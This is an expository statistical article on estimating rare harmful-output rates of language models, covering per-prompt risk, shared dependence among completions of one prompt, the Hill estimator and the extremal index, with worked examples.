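# Shared Prompt Risk and Serial Dependence in Estimating Rare Language Model Failures

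## Prompts, completions and the tail of a pooled sample

Estimating rare language model failures means using a limited set of test answers to work out how often a model will do something it did seldom or never in the test. A language model is a program that continues a text. An evaluator tests one by giving it prompts (questions or instructions) and grading its answers for some unwanted behaviour, such as help with a crime. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million answers will almost certainly not occur in a test of 5,000, but a service that handles a million queries a day will produce it about once a day.

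Suppose an evaluator has 5,000 graded answers, 100 from each of 50 prompts, and wants to estimate the probability of an answer worse than any of them. Counting doesn't help, because the sample contains no such answers. *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics* (Pickands, 1975) proposed a method for estimating the probabilities of future extremely large observations. The general idea is to fit a curve to the largest values in the sample and extend it past the last of them. How far one can trust the extension depends on how the answers were produced. Here they come from only 50 prompts, and answers to the same prompt share that prompt's risk.

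### From a prompt to a completion

A completion is one output that the model produces in answer to a prompt. The model builds it out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, an adjustable setting. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next step. The probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) therefore treats a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens.

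*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service model with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature T = 1, the most likely token has probability 0.637, and the least likely, which would deny the customer's request, has probability 0.019. The least likely token's probability rises to 0.079 at T = 2 and falls to about 0.001 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Software that offers a temperature of zero usually implements it as greedy decoding, which picks the highest-scoring token every time, with no random draw.

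Because an exponential is never zero, every token has some probability at any temperature above zero, and so does every finite text, including those that developers trained the model to avoid. Some decoders keep only the most likely tokens and set the rest to zero, which makes some texts impossible. The risk therefore depends on the sampling settings, and an estimate at one temperature does not carry over to another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns evaluators against lowering the temperature just to get steadier results. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions at T = 1. At T = 0 each chance becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

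### The failure probability of one prompt

The per-prompt failure probability p is the chance that a single completion of a given prompt, sampled with given settings, shows the unwanted behaviour. It equals the sum of the probabilities of all the completions that show that behaviour. Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call it query risk in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

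A low p is easy to overlook when each prompt gets only one answer. Angell and colleagues gave five fairly small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, and compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.0. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of the requests, but at least one harmful sampled answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the shares were 0.3% and 17.9%.

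Another language model judged whether the answers were harmful, and some of the rise may come from its mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of perfectly safe prompts, because each prompt has so many answers. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers, so judge error probably does not account for most of the Llama result.

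Completions can be graded as failure data, which record only whether each one failed, as 1 or 0, or as severity data, which give each one a number, higher for worse. One judge can supply both. The judge in this experiment returns 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and Angell and colleagues count 0.75 and above as a failure. In severity data, "worse than anything observed" means a score above the highest so far, while in failure data it can only mean a failure after a sample that had none.

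### The two-stage model

The evaluator draws m prompts at random from some population of prompts. Each draw fixes the prompt's risk, which is its p in failure data or whatever parameter governs its scores in severity data. The model then produces K completions of each prompt. Given the prompt, these completions are independent. The evaluator analyses all N = mK completions as one pooled sample. Here m = 50, K = 100 and N = 5,000.

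In symbols, with θᵢ for the risk parameter of prompt i and Xᵢⱼ for the grade of its j-th completion:

θᵢ ~ G, independently for i = 1, …, m

Xᵢⱼ given θᵢ ~ F(· | θᵢ), independently for j = 1, …, K

The mixing distribution G is the distribution of the risk parameter θᵢ across prompts. In failure data, θᵢ is the failure probability pᵢ, and the number of failures among the K completions of prompt i is Binomial(K, pᵢ).

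Miller uses the same scheme for ordinary benchmark scores. The questions are drawn from a "super-population" that is never fully observed, and each score is the question's own mean plus random noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance the same way, into the variance between questions and the average variance between answers to the same question. In Miller's example, where the chances are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, these are 1/12 and 1/6. Both papers estimate average scores, for which the variances are enough. A tail estimate also depends on the shape of G, particularly at its risky end.

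Within limits, it is fair to treat a model's completions as independent given the prompt. As Wang points out, a language model can answer the same question many times from scratch, whereas people cannot forget their earlier thoughts before answering again. The evaluator has to start each completion from the same text and with fresh random numbers. Under identical conditions, the same random numbers reproduce the same tokens, so an evaluator who reused one seed could get the same completion 100 times. Hydari and Iqbal also list sources of variation outside the random draw, such as the other requests a server processes in the same batch, which can shift the token probabilities slightly.

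The assumption that prompts are drawn at random is the weaker one. Evaluators often write or pick prompts by hand, which makes it hard to say what population they represent. Risk also depends on wording, so a "prompt" in the two-stage model has to mean an exact text rather than a topic. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of their requests 25 times each. For Llama-3.1-8B, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated p of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ in its original wording and 0.28 in its riskiest paraphrase.

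### The tail index and the Hill estimator

Leave the prompts aside for a moment and treat the pooled sample as N severity scores. Sort them from largest to smallest and write X(1) ≥ X(2) ≥ … ≥ X(N). These sorted values are the order statistics. To say anything about scores beyond X(1) one has to assume a shape for the tail, and a common choice is a power law. For large x,

P(X > x) ≈ C · x^(−α)

The power α is the tail index. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^α, which is 2 if α = 1 and 8 if α = 3, so a small α means a heavy tail. Much of the literature works with γ = 1/α, the extreme value index. Hill (1975), in *A Simple General Approach to Inference About the Tail of a Distribution*, showed how to draw inferences about such a tail from the largest observations, with no model at all for the rest of the distribution. The resulting Hill estimator takes the k largest observations and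 averages their log excess over the next largest:

γ̂ = (1/k) · [ln(X(1)/X(k+1)) + ln(X(2)/X(k+1)) + … + ln(X(k)/X(k+1))]

To see why the estimator works, suppose the power law holds exactly above the threshold u. An observation X that exceeds u then also exceeds u·e^y with probability e^(−αy). So ln(X/u) is exponential with mean 1/α = γ, and its average over the observations above u estimates γ.

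Suppose an evaluator has six scores: 40, 20, 10, 8, 5 and 4. With k = 3, the threshold is the fourth-highest score, 8. The ratios of the top three scores to the threshold are 5, 2.5 and 1.25, and their natural logarithms are 1.609, 0.916 and 0.223. The average of these logarithms, about 0.916, is γ̂, and its reciprocal gives an estimate for α of about 1.09. The evaluator can now estimate the probability of a score above 80, which is worse than any in the sample. Half the scores lie above 8, and 80 is ten times the threshold, so the power law gives a probability of 0.5 × 10^(−1.09), or about 0.04.

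The usual standard error of the Hill estimator is γ/√k, which in the example is 0.916/√3, or about 0.53. *On Tail Index Estimation based on Multivariate Data* (2014) gives the limit law behind this formula. For independent observations, √k(γ̂ − γ) approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance γ² as k grows and k/N shrinks to zero, provided that the tail approaches a power law fast enough. Three observations are far too few for the limit law to apply, but the example shows how sensitive the estimated probability is to error in γ̂. Reducing γ̂ by one standard error lowers the estimated probability of a score above 80 from 0.04 to about 0.001, and increasing it by one standard error raises the probability to about 0.10. With k = 200 out of 5,000 scores, the standard error would be only 7% of γ.

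Choosing k is difficult because a small k leaves few data, while a large k includes scores too low for the power law to hold, which biases the estimate. For the six scores, the estimate is 1.04 with k = 2 and 1.16 with k = 4. Analysts commonly plot γ̂ against k and look for a flat stretch. Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000) found in *How to Make a Hill Plot* that a different way of plotting the values is more revealing, unless the data follow an exact power law (a Pareto distribution).

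The other condition is independence, and no choice of k can restore it. Drees (2007), in *Some aspects of extreme value statistics under serial dependence*, points out that one can still apply estimators developed for independent data to time series, but has to reassess their accuracy. When a pooled sample comes from few prompts, the standard error γ/√k can be far too small.

### Two examples

The calculations below use two artificial populations of prompts. In Example A, each prompt has a rate λ drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Given λ, the prompt's severity scores are independent and exponential with rate λ, so a score exceeds x with probability e^(−λx) and the average score is 1/λ. Prompts with lower rates are more dangerous, with an average score of 0.5 at λ = 2 and 10 at λ = 0.1.

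Example A needs a score with no upper limit, such as the money a failure costs. Many judge scores have a ceiling and only a few possible values, and the Hill estimator does badly on them. On the five-value scale from 0 to 1, if more than k of the completions score 1, every ratio in the formula equals 1 and the estimate is 0, however bad the worst answers were. If exactly k score 1 and the next one scores 0.75, the estimate is ln(1/0.75), about 0.29, which depends only on the spacing of the scale. *A Moment Estimator for the Index of an Extreme-Value Distribution* (Dekkers, Einmahl and de Haan, 1989) extends Hill's estimator beyond power-law tails and also uses the extension to estimate end points. The extended estimator suits a continuous score with a ceiling, but not a score with many tied values at the top.

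Example B has failure data. One prompt in 100 fails with probability 0.1, and the rest are treated as never failing. Softmax sampling gives every text some probability, so their p is not exactly zero, but it is too small for any test of realistic size to turn up a failure.

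## How shared prompt risk differs from serial dependence

Much of the theory of extremes for dependent data concerns time series, such as river levels or share prices, in which neighbouring values tend to be alike. Completions of one prompt are alike because they share that prompt's risk, regardless of their order. This dependence is therefore not serial, even though a program produces the completions one after another.

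### Mixing and exchangeability

A series of observations X₁, X₂, … is stationary if every stretch of a given length has the same joint distribution, wherever the stretch begins. Stationarity alone puts no limit on the dependence, so theorists usually add a condition that makes it fade with distance. The best-known condition is strong mixing. Let A be any event that depends only on the observations up to time k, and B any event that depends only on those from time k + ℓ onwards. The mixing coefficient a(ℓ) is the largest possible gap between the probability of both events and the product of their separate probabilities:

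a(ℓ) = sup |P(A and B) − P(A)·P(B)|

The series is mixing if a(ℓ) shrinks to zero as the distance ℓ grows. A simple example is the autoregressive series Xₜ = φXₜ₋₁ + Zₜ, where each value is φ times the last one plus independent, normally distributed noise. Values h steps apart have correlation φ^h, so if φ = 0.1, the correlation is 0.1 at one step, 0.01 at two and 0.001 at three.

A sequence is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same however one reorders the observations. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent sequences. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that they all have the same structure: an infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent, identically distributed sequences. One can generate any such sequence by first picking a distribution at random and then drawing every observation independently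 from it. For failure data, this means picking a failure probability p from a mixing distribution G. A particular record with k failures in n observations then has probability

∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) dG(p)

This depends on the number of failures but not on where they fall in the record.

The theorem requires an infinite sequence. Two cards dealt from a pack of one red and one black are exchangeable, but if the first is red, the second must be black, and no mixture of independent draws has this property. The requirement is not a problem here because an evaluator can always sample another completion.

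De Finetti's recipe is the two-stage model for a single prompt. To someone who doesn't know the prompt's p, its completions are dependent, because a failure is evidence that the prompt is risky. In Example B, where one prompt in 100 has p = 0.1 and the rest never fail, the first completion of a random prompt fails with probability 0.001. If it fails, the prompt must be risky, so the second completion fails with probability 0.1.

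With several prompts, the evaluator can reorder the completions within each prompt, or swap whole prompts, without changing the joint distribution. Moving a single completion from one prompt to another changes that distribution.

### Order, distance and long runs

Reordering a time series changes the correlations between its positions. In the autoregressive series with φ = 0.1, the first and third values have correlation 0.01, but swapping the second and third values raises the correlation between the first and third places to 0.1. Reordering completions of one prompt leaves their correlations unchanged. A plot of the correlation between neighbours can therefore miss dependence in a pooled sample. For example, if a sample has 50 prompts with 100 completions each, and completions of the same prompt have correlation 0.1, shuffling all 5,000 grades spreads that correlation over every pair, at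 about 0.002 each, which is too little to show up in the plot. Shuffling doesn't change the sample average or its error, so a flat plot doesn't rule out dependence that affects the estimate.

The dependence between completions of the same prompt does not weaken with distance. The 10,000th completion is as strongly correlated with the first as the second is. In Example B, the probability that the first completion and the one ℓ completions later both fail is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, while the product of their separate failure probabilities is 0.000001. The gap is 0.000099 for every ℓ, so the sequence cannot be mixing. In general, this gap equals the variance of the failure probability p across prompts, so it is zero only if all prompts have the same p, in which case the completions are independent.

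Extreme value theory can use a weaker condition than strong mixing, one that concerns only whether observations exceed a high threshold. Ferreira (1998), in *Doubly Stochastic Compound Poisson Processes in Extreme Value Theory*, studied sequences that meet this condition given the value of a random variable X. In one example, X is a random amount added to every term of a series whose own dependence extends only a few steps. When X is unknown, such sequences generally fail the condition, and their exceedances (the observations above the threshold) follow a mixture of the patterns for different values of X. In the simplest case, the number of exceedances is approximately Poisson for each value of X, with a rate that depends on X. For completions, the prompt's risk corresponds to X.

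The practical difference is greatest in a long run. Mixing series are ergodic, which means that averages over one long enough run converge to the population averages. Completions of one prompt are not ergodic, because their averages converge to that prompt's own average. In Example A, the scores of a prompt with rate λ = 2 average about 0.5 over 10,000 completions. Ten million completions would make that estimate more precise, but they would not reveal that a prompt with λ = 0.1 averages 10. In Example B, a long run on one prompt gives a failure rate of either 0 or 0.1, although the population rate is 0.001.

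Well-behaved maxima do not prove the absence of shared risk. Doukhan, Jakubowski and Lang (2015), in *Phantom distribution functions for some stationary sequences*, constructed a mixture by choosing a whole number k at random and then drawing independent observations from a distribution Fₖ. The choice of k holds for the entire run, so the sequence is not ergodic. But the distributions all have the same tail beyond a point that depends on k, so the maximum of a long run behaves like the maximum of independent draws from a single distribution. The construction is artificial, and in Example A the prompts do differ in their far tails.

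### What 10,000 observations are worth

The cost of each kind of dependence shows in the variance of an average. For N observations,

Var(X̄) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

Let each observation have variance σ². The double sum has N terms in which i = j, each equal to σ², and N(N − 1) terms in which i and j differ. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, each of the latter equals ρσ², and so

Var(X̄) = (σ²/N) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

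With N = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, the bracket is 1,000.9, so the average is as precise as one from 10,000/1,000.9, or about 10, independent observations. As N grows, the variance of the average approaches ρσ² instead of zero, so the average can never be more precise than one from 1/ρ = 10 independent observations.

In the autoregressive series, N − h pairs lie h steps apart. Each appears twice in the double sum and has covariance φ^h σ², which gives

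Var(X̄) = (σ²/N) · [1 + 2 Σₕ (1 − h/N) φ^h], for h from 1 to N − 1

With φ = 0.1, the terms become negligible within a few steps, while h/N is still tiny. The sum is therefore close to 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …, or 1/9, and the bracket is close to 1 + 2/9, or 1.222. (For general φ, the bracket is close to (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).) So 10,000 observations are equivalent to 10,000/1.222, or about 8,180, independent ones.

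| Observations | Worth with correlation 0.1 between every pair | Worth in an autoregressive series with φ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 82 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 8,182 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 818,182 |

Neighbouring observations have the same correlation in both columns. The whole difference comes from the distant pairs, which are by far the most numerous.

A constant correlation of 0.1 is not an extreme assumption. In failure data, the covariance between two completions of a random prompt is the variance of p, and each completion has variance μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average failure probability. The correlation is therefore ρ = Var(p)/[μ(1 − μ)]. In Example B this is 0.000099/0.000999, or about 0.099. An evaluator who samples 10,000 completions of one random prompt to estimate the population's failure rate has the equivalent of about 10 independent observations. In 99 cases out of 100,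 the prompt is harmless and the evaluator sees no failures. In the remaining case, the evaluator sees about 1,000 failures, and the estimate is about 100 times too high.

The same completions have an effective sample size of the full 10,000 when used to estimate the failure probability of that one prompt. The effective sample size depends on whether the estimate is for the prompt or the population. These figures apply only to averages, and a tail estimate needs a separate calculation.

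### Contagion or heterogeneity

A cluster of failures may also occur because each failure makes the next more likely. George Pólya devised an urn model that behaves this way. The urn starts with one red ball, which represents a failure, and eight white balls. Each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. The chance of red is 1/9 on the first draw and 2/10 on the second if the first was red. Feller, in *On the Theory of Stochastic Processes, with Particular Reference to Applications*, calls Pólya's distribution the prototype of contagious distributions and gives the general rule. If the initial share of red is r, and each draw adds a fraction δ of the original number of balls, the chance of red after k reds in n draws is (r + kδ)/(1 + nδ). In this urn, r and δ are both 1/9.

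The order of the draws doesn't affect a sequence's probability, even though this looks like serial dependence because every draw changes the contents of the urn. Red followed by white has probability 1/9 × 8/10, and white followed by red has probability 8/9 × 1/10, both of which equal 8/90. The same holds for longer sequences, because the denominators are always 9, 10, 11 and so on, while the reds contribute the numerators 1, 2, 3, … and the whites contribute 8, 9, 10, …, wherever they fall in the sequence.

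The draws are therefore exchangeable, and by de Finetti's theorem they must be a mixture. The mixing distribution is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1), here with a = 1 and b = 8. To check this, pick p from the beta distribution and work out the probability of a particular record with k failures in n trials:

∫ p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) · 8(1 − p)^7 dp = [1·2·…·k] · [8·9·…·(7 + n − k)] / [9·10·…·(8 + n)]

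The right-hand side equals the product of fractions from the urn. Over a long series of draws, the share of red settles near a limit that varies from urn to urn. The limit is below 0.05 in about a third of urns and above 0.3 in about 6%. Any two draws have a correlation of 0.1. For 10,000 draws, Feller's formula for the variance of the number of reds contains the factor 1,000.9 found above.

So an urn that changes with every draw produces the same distribution of outcome sequences as a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. No statistical test can distinguish them, even given the complete ordered record of outcomes from any number of repetitions.

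The problem is old in the study of accidents and disease. In *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, Greenwood and Yule (1920) examined, among other records, the accidents over five weeks of 648 women who made six-inch shells. Of these women, 447 had no accidents and 26 had three or more. If all had run the same constant risk, a Poisson distribution with the same mean would have applied, with about 406 women having no accidents and 8 having three or more. Greenwood and Yule considered two explanations for the excess in both groups. An accident might change a person's liability to further accidents, or people's liabilities might differ from the start. They thought that both no doubt happened in reality.

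They tried to turn each explanation into a formula. For contagion, they let the chance of an accident vary with the number of earlier accidents and found a general solution, but the arithmetic was very heavy and the estimated chances had large errors. For differing liabilities, they gave each worker her own constant accident rate and assumed, for convenience, that the rates followed what is now called a gamma distribution. This leads to the negative binomial distribution, which one can fit using only the mean and variance of the counts. The fitted distribution gave about 442 women with no accidents and 21 with three or more.

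That is a much better fit than the Poisson distribution, but it is not evidence against contagion, because a model with contagion can give the same probabilities. Feller let the draws from Pólya's urn become very frequent and the reds very rare, so that events occur in continuous time. The probability of no event up to time t is then (1 + dt)^(−1/d), where d measures the strength of the contagion. Greenwood and Yule's corresponding formula is (c/(c + 1))^r, where r and c are the constants of the gamma distribution. The two are identical when r = 1/d and c = 1/(dt), and so are the probabilities of one, two or more events. Greenwood and Yule had derived the negative binomial without assuming contagion, but the abstract of an earlier paper by Feller, *On a General Class of "Contagious" Distributions* (1943), puts distributions studied by them, by Pólya and by the statistician Jerzy Neyman into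 one class, called contagious.

Greenwood and Yule were wary of inferring a cause from a good fit. They also tried a scheme in which an accident to one worker makes all the others safer, an assumption they considered absurd. The scheme fitted the records of another shell factory reasonably well, but they did not treat the fit as support for the theory.

Some kinds of contagion can be detected from the order of outcomes. If the chance of failure is 0.1 until the first failure and 0.2 from then on, a failure followed by a success has probability 0.08, and a success followed by a failure has probability 0.09. Enough records of outcomes in order would reveal the difference. But the tables that Greenwood and Yule analysed give only the total for each worker, without the order.

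### Why completions are a clearer case

An evaluator knows how the completions were generated, so they don't have to infer the cause from the counts. Each completion starts in a fresh session, so the input doesn't include earlier completions, and sampling doesn't change the model's weights, the stored numbers from which it computes its token scores. Given fresh random numbers, the 101st completion has the same chance of failure as the first, whatever happened in between. Nothing corresponds to the extra ball in Pólya's urn. Greenwood and Yule had no such knowledge about their workers, who carried some trace of each week into the next.

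An evaluator can still detect some faults in the procedure from the counts. If most prompts fail much more often in the second half of their runs than in the first, the completions are not exchangeable, perhaps because the provider replaced the model midway. But finding no such trend does not establish independence given the prompt, since draws from a Pólya urn are dependent and would show no trend either. The case for independence therefore depends on what the evaluator knows about the system, and it fails for a product that carries memories from one session to the next.

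### More completions or more prompts

Both variances above came from the same double sum, so once the covariances are known, the error of a finished sample's average is known too, whatever the source of the dependence. The source matters when an evaluator has to decide what to collect next.

Suppose a single session with one prompt produces 10,000 outputs, and the correlation between every pair is 0.1, making them worth about 10 independent outputs. If the cause is contagion within the session, as in Pólya's urn, each new session starts again with the original nine balls. Splitting the same number of outputs into 100 sessions of 100 would then make them worth 10,000/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 917. If the cause is a fixed but unknown p, all 100 sessions share it, and the outputs are still worth about 10 as evidence about the population of prompts. Any given record of the first session is equally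 probable under both explanations, but they lead to opposite advice about whether to run more sessions with the same prompt.

For m prompts with K completions each, the variance of the pooled average is

Var(X̄) = σ² · [ρ/m + (1 − ρ)/(mK)]

More completions per prompt shrink only the second term. With ρ = 0.1, a sample of 50 prompts with 100 completions each is equivalent to about 459 independent observations. Adding 5,000 completions by doubling the number per prompt raises this to 478, while adding them by doubling the number of prompts raises it to 917. In the autoregressive series, another 5,000 observations from the same run would improve the estimate nearly as much as 5,000 from a new one.

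With time series, one can also correct the standard error of the Hill estimator for serial dependence. Drees reports a result by Resnick and Stărică for autoregressive series with heavy-tailed shocks. When the estimator is applied to the absolute values of the series, dependence multiplies the usual variance γ²/k by (1 + |φ|^(1/γ))/(1 − |φ|^(1/γ)). For γ = 1/2, this factor is 1.02 at φ = 0.1 and about 9.5 at φ = 0.9. The factor does not depend on the length of the series, so a longer series that allows a larger k still brings the estimate closer to the true value. More completions from a single prompt, however, improve only the estimate of that prompt's own tail.

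## Clusters of extremes and the extremal index

Dependence can lower the maximum of a sample by clustering its extremes. If high river levels come in spells of ten days, 1,000 high days amount to about 100 separate floods, and the worst of 100 floods is usually less severe than the worst of 1,000. For time series, a number called the extremal index measures this effect. The index also applies to completions when the sample has many prompts, but not when all the completions come from one prompt.

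### Leadbetter's theorem

Let Mₙ be the maximum of n observations with a common distribution function F. Suppose the threshold u rises with n so that the expected number of exceedances, n[1 − F(u)], approaches a fixed number τ. If the observations are independent, the probability that none exceeds u, P(Mₙ ≤ u), approaches e^(−τ).

Leadbetter, in *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences* (1983), worked out what replaces this limit in a stationary series. The theorem needs a restriction on long-range dependence, known as condition D. Take two groups of observations separated by a gap that is long but still small compared with n. The event that the first group stays below u must be almost independent of the event that the second group does. If condition D holds and the probability converges at all, then

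P(Mₙ ≤ u) → e^(−θτ), with θ between 0 and 1

Here θ without a subscript is the extremal index, while θᵢ is the risk parameter of a prompt. Since F(u)^n is close to e^(−τ), the limit is close to F(u)^(nθ). The maximum of n observations therefore behaves like the maximum of nθ independent ones from the same distribution.

The proof divides the series into k long blocks. Under condition D the block maxima are nearly independent, so the probability that the whole series stays below u is close to the k-th power of the probability for one block. Each block has 1/k of the observations and τ/k expected exceedances. If ψ(τ) is the limit of the probability for the whole series, then ψ(τ) = ψ(τ/k)^k for every k. The only positive, nonincreasing functions that satisfy this have the form e^(−θτ), where θ does not depend on τ.

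Leadbetter also showed that 1/θ can be read as the mean cluster size, the average number of exceedances in a short block that has at least one. With θ = 0.1, exceedances come in clusters of ten on average. This interpretation holds under broad assumptions but not always, and *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (2010) cites a counterexample.

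Correlation is a poor guide to θ. An autoregressive series with normally distributed noise has θ = 1 even when φ = 0.9, so its extremes do not cluster in the limit. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, contrast this with Student-distributed noise with α degrees of freedom, which has power-law tails. With that noise, the absolute values of the series have θ = 1 − |φ|^α, which is 0.19 for φ = 0.9 and α = 2.

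### A series with known clusters

The theorem is easy to check on the series

X(t) = max(a·X(t − 1), (1 − a)·Z(t))

where a lies between 0 and 1 and the shocks Z(t) are independent with the unit Fréchet distribution, P(Z ≤ x) = e^(−1/x). Each value is either a faded copy of the previous one or a new shock. Leadbetter gives the same series, apart from a scale factor, and credits it to Laurens de Haan.

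If X(t − 1) is unit Fréchet, then so is X(t), because e^(−a/x) · e^(−(1−a)/x) = e^(−1/x). The series stays below u if its first value does and no later shock, multiplied by 1 − a, exceeds u. This gives

P(Mₙ ≤ u) = exp(−[1 + (n − 1)(1 − a)]/u)

For n independent unit Fréchet observations, the probability is exp(−n/u). The maximum of the series therefore has exactly the same distribution as the maximum of 1 + (n − 1)(1 − a) independent observations, and θ = 1 − a. With a = 0.9 and n = 10,000, the series is equivalent in this sense to 1,000.9 independent observations, and its median maximum is about 1,444, compared with 14,427 if all 10,000 were independent.

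A shock that lifts the series above a high threshold u exceeds u/a^j with probability close to a^j, which keeps the series above u for j more steps. The mean cluster size is therefore 1 + a + a² + … = 1/(1 − a), which is ten for a = 0.9.

Analysts have to estimate θ from data, often with the runs estimator. The analyst chooses a threshold and a run length r, and counts an exceedance as the end of a cluster if the next r values are all below the threshold. The estimate is the number of cluster ends divided by the number of exceedances. For example, the record 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0, where 1 marks an exceedance, has four exceedances. With r = 1, three of them end a cluster and the estimate is 0.75. With r = 3, the second and third exceedances belong to the same cluster, so only two end a cluster and the estimate drops to 0.5.

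Cai (2019), in *A nonparametric estimator of the extremal index*, traces this approach to a result by O'Brien, in which θ is the probability that an exceedance is not soon followed by another. In de Haan's series a run length of r = 1 is enough, since only a new shock can lift the series back above the threshold. For most data the right run length is unknown. For wave heights, *The Extremal Index and the Maximum of a Dependent Stationary Pulse Load* (2015) suggests that r should reflect the average length of a storm, because a longer run merges separate storms and a shorter one can split a single storm in two. The threshold is also hard to choose. *Bias correction for estimators of the extremal index* (2011) describes estimates that do not stabilize over any range of thresholds, which makes it hard to justify a particular one.

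### All completions from one prompt

Now suppose that all K completions come from one randomly chosen prompt, and let F(u) be the probability that a completion of that prompt scores at most u. Given the prompt, the maximum stays at or below u with probability F(u)^K. The prompt is random, so

P(M_K ≤ u) = E[F(u)^K]

where E averages over prompts. Independent draws from the pooled distribution would give (E[F(u)])^K instead. The average of a K-th power is never smaller than the K-th power of the average, so the maximum from one prompt tends to be lower.

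In Example A, a score exceeds u with probability e^(−λu) given the prompt's rate λ, and with probability 1/(1 + u) averaged over prompts. The median maximum of 10,000 independent draws from the pooled distribution is about 14,400, but for 10,000 completions of one random prompt it is about 14. The maximum of K exponential scores with rate λ lies near ln(K)/λ. Since the median λ is 0.69 and ln(10,000) is 9.2, a typical prompt's worst score is in the teens. A score in the thousands needs a prompt with a tiny λ, which most evaluators who draw only one prompt will not get.

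| Completions K | Median maximum, one prompt | Median maximum, independent draws | Independent draws with the same median as one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.3 | 144 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 14.0 | 14,400 | 10.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.7 | 1,440,000 | 14.7 |

The last column grows like ln(K), whereas it would grow in proportion to K if a positive θ described these maxima. Dividing it by K gives 0.054, 0.001 and 0.000015. The extremal index is the limit of this ratio, which is zero. At u = 10,000, a run of 10,000 completions has one expected exceedance. The probability of at least one exceedance is 0.63 if the draws are independent, but only about 0.001 if the completions all come from one prompt. In the single-prompt case, runs with any exceedances have about 1,000 on average.

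Leadbetter's argument fails at the step that multiplies the probabilities for separate blocks. In Example A, 5,000 completions of one prompt all stay below 14 with probability 0.52. Two independent blocks of that size would both stay below 14 with probability 0.27, but two blocks from the same prompt do so with probability 0.50. Discarding completions between the blocks would not remove this dependence, because both blocks would still share λ.

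Doukhan and colleagues replace the pooled distribution with another distribution whose independent draws have the right maximum. They call this replacement a phantom distribution function. It exists for a mixture they constructed, even though the mixture's extremal index is zero. In that mixture, a random positive whole number k takes each value with probability 1/[k(k + 1)]. Let vₙ be the n-th in a rising list of levels. Given k, each observation exceeds vₙ with probability 1/n if n is at least k², and with certainty otherwise.

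When n = 10,000, k is at most 100 with probability 100/101, and the run then has one expected exceedance of vₙ. Otherwise, all 10,000 observations exceed it. The expected number over all cases is 100, so independent draws from the pooled distribution would avoid an exceedance with probability e^(−100). The actual probability is 0.36. As n grows, the expected number of exceedances grows like √n, but the probability of none stays near 1/e, so no positive θ can relate the two. The pooled distribution gives a lot of weight to values of k that do not occur in most runs.

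Example A has no phantom distribution. With independent draws from any distribution, doubling the sample squares the probability that every draw stays below a given level, so a probability of 0.5 falls to 0.25. In Example A, going from 10,000 to 20,000 completions of one prompt lowers that probability only from 0.5 to about 0.475.

In the mixed Poisson limits that Ferreira derived, the probability of no exceedance approaches E[e^(−τ(X))], where τ(X) is the expected number of exceedances given the hidden variable X. Suppose half the prompts average 2τ exceedances in a run of K completions and the other half produce none. The overall average is τ, and the probability of no exceedance is (1 + e^(−2τ))/2. At τ = 1 this is 0.568, which matches e^(−θτ) if θ = 0.57. At τ = 3 it is 0.501, which would require θ = 0.23. The probability never falls below one half, however large τ becomes, because half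 the prompts produce no exceedances.

Ferreira's theorem also covers hidden variables that change cluster size. In one example, the series repeats each shock either twice or three times, depending on a single random choice at the start. Exceedances then come in pairs throughout some runs and in triples throughout the others, so no run has the average cluster size.

*Limiting Behavior of Maxima under Dependence* (Herrmann, Hofert and Nešlehová, 2024) covers dependent sequences in general, including the exchangeable ones for which Berman derived limits in 1962. It shows that the maximum can have any continuous distribution as its limit, since every observation could be a copy of the first. It also gives conditions under which one can scale the maximum of n dependent observations like the maximum of a smaller number rₙ of independent ones. Example A meets these conditions with rₙ = ln(n), which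 is the slow growth shown in the table.

### Many prompts with a fixed number of completions

Most evaluations use more than one prompt. Keep K fixed and let the number of prompts m grow, and the extremal index becomes useful again. Let q be the probability that a completion of a given prompt exceeds u. The prompts are independent, so

P(M ≤ u) = (E[(1 − q)^K])^m

Buriticá and colleagues define a version of the index for blocks of a time series. It divides the probability that a block contains an exceedance by the expected number of exceedances in the block. Treating each prompt as a block gives

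θ_K = E[1 − (1 − q)^K] / (K · E[q])

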